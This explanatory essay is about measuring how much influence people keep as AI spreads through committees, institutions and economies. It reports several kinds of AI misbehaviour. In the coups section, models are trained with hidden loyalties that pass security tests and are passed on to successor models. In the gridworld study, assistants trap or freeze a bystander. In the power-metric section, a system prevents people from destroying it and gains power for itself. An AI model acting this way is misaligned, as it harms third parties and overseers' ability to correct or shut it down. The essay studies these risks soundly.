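Penrose knew that real voters don't toss coins, but he defended treating their votes as random. He argued in 1952 that voting is "much more at random than it appears to be to the voter", because the future decisions of representatives are hard to predict. Felsenthal and Machover instead defend the assumption by treating the measure as describing the power a voting rule gives a voter before anyone knows what the voters want. Coleman likewise thought that such an analysis could help predict behaviour, but not on its own.

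The assumption matters far more in large groups. If all 20,000 residents of the hypothetical town voted at random in a referendum, each would have a power of about 0.0056, and their powers would add up to about 113. A bloc of 400 residents would decide more than 99% of referendums, because the margin among the other 19,600 would rarely exceed 400. But if each of the others had a 55% chance of voting yes, they would typically produce a yes majority of nearly 2,000. The bloc would then almost never change the result, and neither would any individual. In a committee of five, the same 55% chance would reduce a member's power only from 0.375 to about 0.37.

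Voters may also lean the same way, in a direction no one knows in advance. Suppose all five members have the same chance of voting yes, and every value of that chance is equally likely. Each member is then pivotal in 20% of votes under both majority rule and unanimity, which matches Shapley and Shubik's figure. Felsenthal and Machover object that this assumes voters act "like identical clones". Most committees of people don't fit that assumption, but a committee that consults a single AI model may.

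### When everyone gains and the group loses

In many settings, unlike voting under fixed rules, each person's attempt to gain influence changes what the others can do. Suppose two rival states are each considering letting AI systems decide when to fire back. If only one does, it can react faster and gains influence over a disputed border. Its rival then has a reason to do the same, and recovers the influence it lost. Neither is now faster than the other, and neither government has time to stop an exchange of fire once it begins. Each state has more influence than it would if it alone had held back, but together they have less influence over whether there is a war.

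Delegating decisions can have the same result without any rivalry. Suppose the five committee members share an aim but struggle to read all the papers. Judging alone, each votes for the option that serves that aim 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Because the mistakes partly cancel out, the majority is right about 68% of the time. An AI system that reads everything would be right 65% of the time, so each member can improve her own vote by delegating it.

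When one member hands her vote to the AI system, the committee's accuracy rises to about 70%. When a second member does the same, it falls back to about 68%, because those two votes are now wrong in the same cases. Once a third member does so, the system controls a majority and the committee is right 65% of the time. The committee is then less accurate than when it started, even though each vote handed over became more accurate. The members could avoid this by using systems that make different mistakes.

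If all five members delegate their votes to the AI, no member can change a result by taking back her vote alone, because the AI would still have four. Two members together can't either, but three can. So the group keeps its full influence in principle, while each member's influence, taken alone, is zero.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI system can also disempower someone it was never built to affect. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated this on a five-by-five grid with a user, a bystander, and an assistant that works only for the user. The user and the bystander try to reach squares that keep changing, and boxes can block their way. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment, using Klyubin and colleagues' measure in bits, calculated over three steps. They trained others to work out the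 user's goal and help her reach it.

The researchers count an assistant as disempowering the bystander if she has less empowerment than she would with an assistant that acts at random. They tested each of four kinds of assistant on 100 random layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment, assistant increases user's empowerment | Layouts with disempowerment, assistant infers user's goal |
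|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants disempowered the bystander in several ways. Some pushed boxes towards her goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal themselves. In one layout, the assistant left her trapped in the corner where she started because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated her movements as noise. Assistants that increased the user's empowerment already assumed the bystander would move at random, so they had less reason to stop her.

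The 96% figure is by far the strongest evidence. Most of the other figures are not far from 50%, and an assistant that was as likely to help a bystander as to harm her could produce a rate near that, because any fall in empowerment counts. The simulated people also never changed their behaviour in response, whereas a real bystander might complain or get an assistant of her own. Both kinds of assistant faced the same layouts, so the experiment does show that harm to others depends on what the assistant is trying to achieve. More powerful assistants weren't always worse.

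Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant working only for the user had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached her goals significantly less often. The researchers gave the two people equal weight but point out that there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

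### Weighing one person's power against another's

If individuals' influence is simply summed, one person's large gain can outweigh another's loss of nearly all of theirs. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that limits such tradeoffs, as an objective for AI systems. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from a list of explicit conditions.

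As in the example of the useless switches, they score a person by her chances of reaching the goals she might have, allowing for her mistakes and for what other people do. They then raise each chance to a power greater than 1 (they suggest 2) and add up the results. The total, X, is roughly the number of goals she can choose between, and her individual power is log₂ X bits. Squaring favours reliable options. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, X is 2, but if she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, X is 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

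To combine people, they add up the reciprocals of X. In the simplest version:

Aggregate power = −log₂ (1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)

Suppose the town's baker and a worker at the plant can each choose between four goals. Each has 2 bits of power, and the aggregate is −log₂ (1/4 + 1/4) = 1 bit. Then an AI system increases the baker's options to 16 and reduces the worker's to 2. The sum of their powers rises from 4 bits to 5, but the aggregate falls to −log₂ (1/16 + 1/2), or about 0.83 bits. The worker's loss of 1 bit outweighs the baker's gain of 2 because the aggregate is more sensitive to changes in power for people who have less of it.

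The long-term measure combines this aggregate over all future moments, with later ones counting for less. A period of very low power counts heavily, so a later period of high power can't easily make up for it. The revised version can also penalise uncertainty about how much power people will have.

In the simplest version, if someone loses their last choice between two options, no gain for one other person who already has at least two can make up for it. But two other people can outweigh the loss if each goes from two options to five. Heitzig and Potham can strengthen the protection by raising each reciprocal to a power ξ before adding. In their revised paper, they prove that the gains of k other people who start with two options each can never make up for the loss if k is no more than 2^ξ − 1. Protecting each of the town's 20,000 residents against all the others would require a ξ of about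 14.3, and protecting each of eight billion people would require about 33. At such values, the aggregate depends almost entirely on the people with the least power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

For the committee, the measure surprisingly puts unanimity slightly ahead of majority rule. Suppose each member has two possible goals, that the proposal passes and that it fails, and everyone else votes at random. Under majority rule, a member who votes for what she wants gets it 11 times out of 16, so X = 2 × (11/16)² ≈ 0.95. Under unanimity, she can always make the proposal fail but can make it pass only 1 time in 16, so X = 1 + (1/16)² ≈ 1.004. The aggregate is about −2.32 bits under unanimity, −2.40 under majority rule and −3.09 under a dictator. Unanimity leads because squaring the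 probabilities gives extra weight to the certainty of a veto. Without squaring, X is exactly 1 plus the Penrose power, and majority rule comes out well ahead. Which rule gives people more power therefore depends on how much one values being certain of a result.

The measure also omits some kinds of power. An all-powerful person adds nothing to the sum of reciprocals, so an AI system would gain nothing by giving more power to people who already have a great deal. But for the same reason, the aggregate reflects a concentration of power only if other people lose options. The AI system's own power doesn't count. Heitzig and Potham note that their system might acquire more power for itself than it gives people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. People could then gain power by this measure and still suffer what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

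Their analysis also suggests that such a system would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because permanently losing its help would leave them with less power. Each person would keep more options, but the group would lose the option of getting rid of the system. Nobody knows how the measure would work in a real society. In Heitzig and Potham's only experiment, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key and unlock a door for one person, so it never had to weigh the power of several people.

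The aggregate depends only on the powers of individuals, so it can miss goals that people can reach only together. A resident who wanted to save the meadow by the river could do little alone, even if the town as a whole could save it. If the town loses that ability, her own chance of success hardly changes. In a footnote to the revised paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest also measuring the power of every group by its ability to reach goals its members share. A committee of five contains 31 groups, counting single members, but the town of 20,000 contains 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ − 1, so someone would have to decide which groups matter.

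## Do people inside an institution gain influence when automation makes it stronger?

A firm or a ministry has rules that let its members act together even when they disagree, so it can become more powerful without anyone inside it becoming more powerful. In the hypothetical town, the council became able to detect unlicensed building from aerial photographs, but the councillors mostly signed what the planning system gave them.

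An institution's external power is what it can bring about, including what it can make outsiders do. Internal control is the influence particular people have over how it uses that power. Chin and colleagues note that an entity that sets goals may contain smaller ones with goals of their own. A hospital can therefore gain control over its waiting lists while its surgeons lose control over which patients they see first.

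### Four combinations

Automation can raise or lower external power, and it can raise or lower internal control. All four combinations are possible.

| | People inside gain control | People inside lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Institution gains power | A farmers' cooperative uses AI to bargain with supermarkets, and any member can use it to question the accounts | A plant makes more food with a third of its old workforce, and those who remain can't stop production |
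| Institution loses power | A police force makes officers check every automated identification, and it closes fewer cases | A tax office dismisses its inspectors, its software fails, and nobody left can assess a return by hand |

The column headings simplify a lot, because "people inside" includes leaders, staff, owners and, in a public body, citizens. At the plant, the owner gained control as the workers lost it. A minister who can change benefit payments overnight gains control over officials who used to delay her. Whether citizens also gain depends on whether they elected her to make the change or relied on the officials to prevent it.

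We can't tell from a rise in a plant's output whether its foreman has gained control, because the rise doesn't show what the plant would do if he wanted something else.

### An institution can decide what its members reject

*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, is the standard account of how an organisation can have aims of its own. A group agent, in their sense, is an organised group that forms its own judgements and goals and acts on them. It needs a procedure that turns its members' judgements into a consistent set, but it needs no mind beyond theirs.

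A problem that legal scholars first noticed in courts shows why this is difficult. Three judges must decide whether a builder is liable for breaking a contract. The law makes him liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
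| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for liability while a majority rejects liability. This is the discursive dilemma. If the court votes only on the verdict, the builder wins, but the court can't give a reason for its decision that a majority accepts. If it votes on the two conditions and lets the verdict follow, the builder loses, although two of the three judges think he should win.

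With two yes-or-no questions and three judges, there are 64 possible patterns of answers, and the two procedures give different verdicts in 6 of them, about 9%. Real judges don't answer at random, so the rate in practice could be higher or lower.

Suppose the builder is liable only if he also caused a loss, and each of the three judges thinks a different one of the three conditions fails. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so a court that votes on conditions holds him liable although all three judges think he isn't.

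Each judge still has influence in these cases. In the original case, Judge B could clear the builder by answering that there was no contract. But she believes there was one, so she would have to misstate her view to get the verdict she thinks correct. Whoever chose the procedure had more effect on the case than she can by voting sincerely.

An automated institution also has procedures, often built into its software. If a system breaks a board's decision into questions, collects the answers and draws the conclusion, the person who wrote the questions may have more influence over the decision than any director. The board could change the questions, but only if someone notices that the answers keep leading to conclusions the directors don't want.

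### Why leaders have needed other people

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow and wanted Alpha, an elite unit of the security service, to storm the Russian parliament building. Its members declined, and the coup collapsed within three days. Leaders have always faced some risk of such refusals, because they can't personally arrest crowds, collect taxes or run a factory.

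According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers and police restrain a government by more than refusing particular orders. If it badly mistreats them, or the part of the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Civilian officials have a quieter form of this influence because they interpret the rules they apply. Most of them never refuse anything, but a minister drafting an order has to consider whether they might.

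How much the need for cooperation protects people depends on how many must cooperate and who chooses them. Suppose a ruler needs any 60 of 100 soldiers to carry out an unlawful order, and each is as likely to obey as to refuse, whatever the others do. The chance that at least 60 obey is about 3%. If machines do the soldiers' work and only three technicians must cooperate, with the same odds for each, the chance rises to 12.5%. If the ruler can also choose three loyal people from the hundred, success is nearly certain, whereas finding 60 loyal people would be much harder.

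Soldiers don't decide independently. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) analyses coups as coordination problems, in which officers try to join whichever side they expect to win. Both refusal and obedience can therefore spread quickly. Automation would remove most of the people whose decisions affect the outcome.

The public can benefit when an institution's staff lose the power to refuse. Officials have used delay to frustrate elected governments, and police officers have declined to protect people they disliked. If software applies a new housing law fairly where clerks used to favour their friends, citizens may gain influence through the government they elected. But the same software could apply an unlawful order just as smoothly.

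### AI-enabled coups

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper argues that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy, and it describes three ways this could happen.

In the most direct case, a head of state or military commander replaces human staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. He then doesn't have to persuade officers to join a coup, because the systems that would carry it out already follow his orders. He may not have planned a coup when he automated, since each replacement could have an ordinary justification, such as cost or speed.

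The people building AI systems may also give them hidden loyalties. A developer could train a model to behave normally and pass security tests, then act on the developer's behalf once armed forces or ministries depend on it. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. This could give influence to someone who may hold no office in the institution, while its official leaders believe they are in charge until the systems stop obeying them.

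The remaining route is exclusive access to AI that surpasses people at planning, persuasion, designing weapons or attacking computer systems. A few officials or executives could use it to build up their position before anyone else has a comparable adviser. This requires no disloyal AI and, at first, no change in the army's staffing.

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to make AI systems refuse to help with coups, to audit them for hidden loyalties, and to share access to the strongest systems among several parties. They want governments to buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. AI systems that refuse could replace some of the protection that soldiers provided by being able to refuse. But copies of one model would probably all respond the same way, so anyone who can alter the model could remove every refusal at once. Buying from several suppliers would make that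 harder.

The report analyses threats that don't yet exist, and its probabilities are judgements. A ruler with automated forces would still depend on people to supply electricity, chips and repairs, at least until machines do that too. He would also have to trust systems he may be unable to check. But the report's central point is hard to dispute. If carrying out an order takes fewer willing people, fewer people can refuse a leader with bad intentions.

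### What oil states can tell us

Rentier states, which rely on oil or similar income, are the closest thing Kulveit and colleagues have to a test of whether citizens lose control over a government that needs them less. The economist Hazem Beblawi defined such states partly by the fact that only a few people help generate the income, while the rest of the population shares or spends it.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) was the first cross-national statistical test of that question. Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and a democracy scale from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. He compared states by the value of their oil, gas and coal exports as a share of national income, allowing for income per person, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of industrialised countries) and how democratic each state had been five years earlier. He estimated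 that relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995, when fuel exports were worth about 45% of national income, lowered a state's score by 1.5 points.

Equal dependence on other minerals lowered the score by 2.1 points, but exports of food and other farm products showed no such effect. That contrast fits the argument about AI, because farming employs many people for each dollar of exports and mining employs few. But we can't conclude from it that employment is what matters, because farm exports also bring less money directly to the state, and Ross expected both differences to matter.

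The size of the effect depended on how rich a country already was. For a country of 20 million people, Ross's model predicted that an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower its democracy score by 0.93 points after five years if income was $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. A rich democracy might therefore also withstand a lot of AI income, although oil never threatened to replace most of its workers.

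Ross tested several explanations and found tentative support for each. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend on patronage, which weakens demands for accountability, and they can pay for larger security forces. Oil wealth may also raise incomes without the changes in work and education that usually accompany growth. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, criticized the tax argument, finding little evidence that taxation in the region had ever led people to demand democratic government.

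A bigger problem is in one of Ross's footnotes. When he added fixed effects, which in practice compare each country with itself over time, oil no longer had a significant effect, though income and the country's earlier regime did. The link he found when comparing different countries might therefore come from something lasting about oil states, such as their colonial history, that would have made them undemocratic even without oil.

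Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Their data went back as far as 1800, long before most oil states produced oil, so they could test whether a country became less democratic as its own resource income grew. They concluded that there was no such resource curse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed the same data with the same models but divided the period. They found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil wealth had clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries taking control of oil income during the 1970s. Much of that income had previously gone to foreign companies.

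Missing data may explain part of the disagreement. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics, so researchers who drop every country and year with a gap over-represent democracies. In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, Lall re-estimated seven studies after filling each gap several times with values predicted from the rest of the data. The new estimates undermined Ross's original result, which had started the debate, and contradicted Haber and Menaldo, but supported the claim in *The big oil change* that the harm began after the nationalisations. Filling gaps assumes that the known data can predict the missing data well enough, but dropping incomplete cases usually requires a stronger assumption.

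*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tests the effect in the other direction, using 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. That count alone exaggerates the effect, because many countries became more democratic in the same decades for other reasons, so the paper also compares these countries with the overall trend and with their own path before the peak. Their relative democracy scores had risen by 9 percentage points on average after 15 years, and by about 20 among the larger producers. The timing of a country's peak depends partly on geology, which makes this evidence more convincing than a simple comparison of oil states with others.

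Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* suggests that the resource curse may hold only at certain times or in certain places. The United States and Canada became industrial powers partly through resource income and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

On balance, the evidence since about 1980 supports a link between oil income and less accountable government, following a shift in oil ownership toward governments in the 1970s. If the analogy holds, citizens would be most at risk where a government collects AI income directly and needs little from them. The share of the economy that AI runs would matter less. Where governments have to bargain with privately owned AI companies, those companies may be in a stronger position than voters.

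The evidence on oil also covers only part of the question. Oil strengthens rulers against citizens, which concentrates influence. The studies did not cover whether rulers lost control to their own ministries, and oil can't advise a minister or run her department.

### Masters or figureheads?

Davidson's coup-maker gains power when AI removes the people who could refuse him. Jan Kulveit starts from the same premise and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about leaders. He expects AI systems in institutions to serve the institution's interests, and the people nominally in charge to sign what the systems produce. In an exchange with Davidson, he gave the example of the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from a series of bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a large say in the customs and could spend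 the proceeds. The authority still collects in the king's name, but he now has practically no say in it.

Kulveit thinks this is ordinary for large organisations, whose heads often serve the organisation more than they direct it. He sees two possibilities for AI in the US government. If the systems serve the government as a whole, officials end up approving decisions that no particular person made. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic has become a personal dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that.

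Davidson asks what would make government AI loyal to the state rather than to its officials, and why those officials wouldn't foresee this and adjust the systems' goals. Davidson also asks why systems that did serve the state wouldn't pursue its formal aims, such as protecting its people.

List and Pettit's example of the judges suggests part of an answer to his last question. A court can reach verdicts that every judge rejects, without anyone intending it, because its procedure was designed to handle one question at a time. An AI system that learned from a ministry's files would learn how the ministry actually decides, which may differ from the purpose the law gives it. But the example also supports Davidson's case for correction, because judges who saw that they kept reaching verdicts they all rejected would change the procedure if they had the authority.

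Kulveit's co-authors give other reasons why leaders might fail to act. Leaders already appoint bad advisers when good ones are available, so an honest AI adviser might be ignored or never chosen. A leader might also understand the danger and accept it, if the arrangement kept him rich and powerful for his lifetime and the loss came later. His rivals would then feel pressure to make similar bargains to keep up.

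Another objection is that English kings knew they were losing control. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed in 1649, and in 1688 James II lost his throne to a successor who accepted limits. Later kings remembered these examples and the execution of Louis XVI in France when Parliament asked for more power. If AI systems took power in this way, it would look much more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

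A defender of the figurehead view can accept most of this. The violence explains how Parliament got the king's powers, but not why the revenue service kept working for someone else in his name. Institutions can outlast a change in who controls them, so familiar titles and ceremonies are very weak evidence of who has influence. Still, the influence the king lost went to Parliament and later to voters. The example shows that a person can have formal authority without influence, but it isn't a case of humans losing influence altogether.

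The dispute is easier to investigate if we ask what a leader needs to stay in control. Chin and colleagues require that she can set and reset goals and has a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Davidson's officials would adjust the AI's goals, which assumes they can still sense what is happening and intervene. A minister who learns about her department only through its AI system's reports may not notice when something is wrong. One who does notice may be unable to intervene if she has no staff who can run the department without the system. Either minister could still have the legal right to give orders.

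An inspector general with her own staff, or a rival AI system from another supplier, would restore some of the minister's ability to see what is happening. Keeping people trained to do the work would restore some of her ability to act. These safeguards cost money, and competition gives institutions a reason to cut them. The figurehead outcome therefore seems avoidable but easy to drift into. Its likelihood depends on how often institutions pay for safeguards they rarely need. Whether leaders lose anything to AI that stays obedient is part of a wider argument between Davidson and Kulveit.

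### Counting the people an action needs

The example of the 100 soldiers suggests a measure of how much an institution's leaders depend on others. For any action, one can find the size of the smallest group whose cooperation would be enough to carry it out, and of the smallest group whose refusal would stop it. In the example, 60 soldiers are enough to carry out the action, and 41 can stop it by refusing. After automation, three technicians are enough, and any one of them can stop it.

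Each technician has far more influence than a soldier had, because one soldier's refusal rarely mattered on its own. So the people who remain in an automated institution can gain influence even while its staff as a whole lose it. But a technician keeps this influence only if the leader can't quickly replace him. If 500 other qualified technicians were willing to do the job, his refusal would only delay it. A useful measure of influence therefore has to include how long the institution would take to find a substitute.

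An auditor could apply this to a list of serious actions, such as cutting off a district's benefits, releasing a new AI model or deleting an archive, tracing each year who has the passwords, keys and legal powers for each one. Job titles would mislead her, because a director may have the authority to sign an order, but an engineer may be able to block it in practice, or a system may be able to carry it out before either of them has seen it.

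This measure doesn't capture whether people use their ability to refuse, and a large number isn't always good. Coleman's analysis of the United Nations Security Council showed how easily a body with many vetoes becomes unable to act. A hospital that needs twelve signatures for an urgent operation has plenty of internal control, but the patient may die before everyone has signed.

### Time, overrides and the cases that test them

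Human review time per decision is simple to calculate. An official who spends eight hours approving 240 recommendations gives each one two minutes on average. That might be enough for a parking permit but far too little for an asylum claim, so the figure is useful only when compared with the time a careful person would need.

In April 2024, during the war in Gaza, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants as targets. An intelligence officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly checking that the person was male. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's account rests on anonymous officers, and no outside investigator has been able to time the reviews.

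If the account is right, the officer had little influence over who was targeted. His commanders had more, because they had decided that such a short check was enough. A 20-second check can therefore mean that the person at the screen has lost control while the people who set the rules have gained it. We can't tell from the length of the check whether those people understood what the system was doing.

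In an extreme case from civilian government, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system find fraud and impose penalties between 2013 and 2015 without a person checking each case. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. It had gained power over claimants, who had money taken from them. The agency's officials had influence over the system as a whole, since they could have switched it off, but none over individual decisions. The software was far simpler than current AI, and the failure came from what the agency let it do.

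Override rates, which measure how often people reject a system's recommendation, are hard to interpret. For example, no British monarch has refused assent to a bill since Queen Anne in 1708, so the crown's override rate has been zero for over three centuries. That could be because monarchs agreed with every bill, or because ministers never sent them one they would refuse. We could tell which only if a monarch wanted to refuse a bill and tried to.

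A positive override rate can also be misleading. Suppose two planning offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrules 40. Staff in the first office overrule 38 wrong recommendations and 2 right ones. Staff in the second overrule 40 at random, which on average catches 2 of the wrong ones. Both offices have an override rate of 4%, but the first corrects 76% of the errors and the second about 4%. It is more useful to measure how much more often people overrule bad recommendations than good ones.

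Faults in an automated system sometimes reveal whether the people using it still have influence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a computer-generated risk score, and for a time a fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Those workers had real control, at least over individual cases. They also had their own information, because they had spoken to the caller. Staff who see only what the system shows them might have missed the errors.

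An institution can test its people's influence without waiting for a fault. Airports already insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners are paying attention. A ministry could add some recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many its officials reject, provided it stopped the wrong ones before they reached the public. It could also test its leaders by having a minister order a harmless change, such as a different priority for repairs, and measuring how long the repairs take to change.

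### How much of the work AI leads

AI companies automate their own work earlier than most institutions, so they offer an early look at these changes. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work that counted as led by Claude, and Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. Errors in those ratings may change as the models change, which would make the trend harder to measure.

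The index measures who does the work, not who controls it. An executive could delegate a quarter of the company's research to automated systems and keep full power to stop or redirect it, as she did when human teams led it. The rise from 1% to 26% therefore doesn't show whether her control grew, shrank or stayed the same. It is more informative about her researchers. If people were once needed to lead that quarter of the work and no longer are, a group of researchers who object to a project have less leverage from refusing to work on it, though this depends on how many are needed to supervise it.

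To find out, Anthropic or an outside evaluator could record how many people would have to cooperate to continue each project, how long supervisors spend on each decision, and what share of planted errors they catch. If AI led a growing share of the work while these three measures held steady, people would be handing over work but keeping control. If supervisors caught fewer errors as that share grew, the company could be producing more research while the people inside it had less say in what it produced.

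## How can loss to AI be told apart from concentration among a few people?

When supervisors at an AI company lose influence over its research, that influence may have moved to executives or to AI. To tell which, an investigator needs to know both the share of influence that humans hold and the effective number of humans who hold it.

### Two numbers and one index

Suppose for now that influence comes in shares that add up to 1. Let H be the share that humans hold, so AI systems hold 1 − H. The division of H among humans can be described with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists calculate for a market by adding up the squares of the firms' shares. One divided by the index is the effective number of holders, an interpretation that *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, takes from Adelman (1969). If four holders each have 25% of H, the index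 is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the index is 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.9.

It is tempting to put people and AI systems in one list and calculate a single index for all of them. Suppose a person holds a fraction p of what humans hold. Her share of everything is H × p, and its square is H² × p². Adding these squares for all people gives H² times the sum of squares among humans. The same steps for AI systems give:

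Pooled sum = H² × (sum among humans) + (1 − H)² × (sum among AI systems)

*The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration* (2022) treats the index as the chance that two dollars go to the same firm, which makes the formula easier to understand. If someone picks two small pieces of influence at random, both belong to humans with probability H². When they do, the sum among humans is the chance that both belong to the same person. Both pieces belong to AI systems with probability (1 − H)². Mixed pairs add nothing, because a human and an AI system can't be the same holder.

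The pooled index can therefore rise because a few people have gained on the rest, because a few AI systems have gained on the others, or because H has changed, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which.

### One hundred people

Suppose 100 people start with 1% of influence each, so H, the human share of influence, is 1 and there are 100 effective human holders. If influence becomes concentrated so that ten of them hold 10% each and the other 90 hold nothing, H is still 1 but the number of effective holders falls to 10. If instead AI systems that answer to nobody gain 50% and each person keeps 0.5%, H falls to 0.5 but there are still 100 effective human holders, because people divide their half equally.

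| Case | H | Effective human holders | Pooled sum | Pooled effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Concentration in ten people | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Transfer to one AI system | 0.5 | 100 | 0.2525 | 4 |
| Transfer to three AI systems, with 25%, 15% and 10% | 0.5 | 100 | 0.0975 | 10.3 |
| Transfer to 100 equal AI systems | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 | 200 |

When three AI systems take half of all influence, the pooled index is almost the same as when ten people take everything. When 100 equal AI systems take half, the pooled effective number doubles, so influence seems to have spread out even though every person has lost half of their influence.

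Leaving AI systems out of the index causes other mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence* squares only the shares of participants that its sources name, so its figures are lower bounds on concentration. In the transfer case, squaring only the people's shares gives 0.0025, or 400 effective holders. This is a valid lower bound, but it doesn't describe how concentrated influence is. An investigator who also removes the AI systems' shares from the total gets 100 effective holders, the same as in the baseline.

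Either number alone can also mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki score meaningful human agency from 0 to 1, and acknowledge that the score leaves open how people divide their influence. Such a score could be as high in the concentration case as in the baseline. A measure of inequality among humans is the same in the transfer case as in the baseline, so it cannot detect the transfer. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI system pursuing their aggregate of human power might both shift power between people and widen the gap between people and AI systems, which is a reason to report the two changes separately.

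There is no obvious danger level for either number. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market as highly concentrated if the sum exceeds 0.18, which corresponds to about 5.6 equal firms. If ten people in a population of 100 hold equal shares of all the influence, the sum is only 0.1, so they would not count as highly concentrated even though the other 90 have no influence. Ten shops may be plenty for customers, who can take their money to a competitor, but people without influence have no similar power. *Measuring the Concentration of Control in Contemporary Ethereum* (2023), a study of a blockchain network, also cautions that the index suits services from a small number of providers better than the ownership or control of an asset. The effective number also ignores people who hold nothing, so it is 10 whether those ten people are in a population of 100 or 10,000. Investigators should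 therefore always report the population size with it.

### Who gets credit for the AI half?

The transfer case assumes that nobody controls the AI systems. Suppose instead that ten of the 100 people own the systems and effectively control them. Each owner then holds 0.5% directly and 5% through AI, for a total of 5.5%, while each of the other 90 still holds 0.5%. The sum of squares is 10 × 0.055² + 90 × 0.005² = 0.0325. H returns to 1, and the effective number of holders is 1/0.0325, or about 31.

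AI systems may do exactly the same work whether influence has been lost to AI or concentrated among a few people. The investigator finds concentration rather than loss to AI if she credits that work to the systems' owners. She may also credit the owners with only part of it.

| Share of the AI half that the ten owners decide | H | Effective human holders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 100 |
| Half | 0.75 | 50 |
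| All | 1 | 31 |

An investigator who credits more of the AI systems' influence to their owners will find less transfer to AI and more concentration. If all 100 people owned and directed the systems equally, she would find neither. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about what the systems do and still measure different amounts of transfer and concentration. Tests of authorisation, tracking and counterfactual influence can give different answers about how much to credit to the owners, so an investigator has to state which test she used.

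The two cases look the same to the 90 people who own nothing, because each person has 0.5% either way. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) makes a similar point about income. In its model, outsiders may own some of a country's AI and physical capital, such as robots and computer chips. Whether these outsiders are foreigners or autonomous AI systems makes no difference to inequality among the country's residents, because the residents don't receive the income in either case. An investigator who looks at only one country could therefore mistake a loss to foreign owners for a loss to machines.

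Inequality among people can fall while humans as a whole lose out to AI. In one of Growiec and colleagues' scenarios, AI systems control their own earnings but respect human property, so people and AI systems build up capital side by side. Inequality among people rises at first, because few people own much capital or AI. It may later fall, as AI systems come to own nearly all the capital and the human economy stagnates beside theirs. Someone who tracked only this inequality would see an improvement while H fell towards 0. Growiec and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is, and they leave markets and preferences largely unspecified. But the scenario is internally consistent, which is enough to show that falling inequality is poor evidence against transfer.

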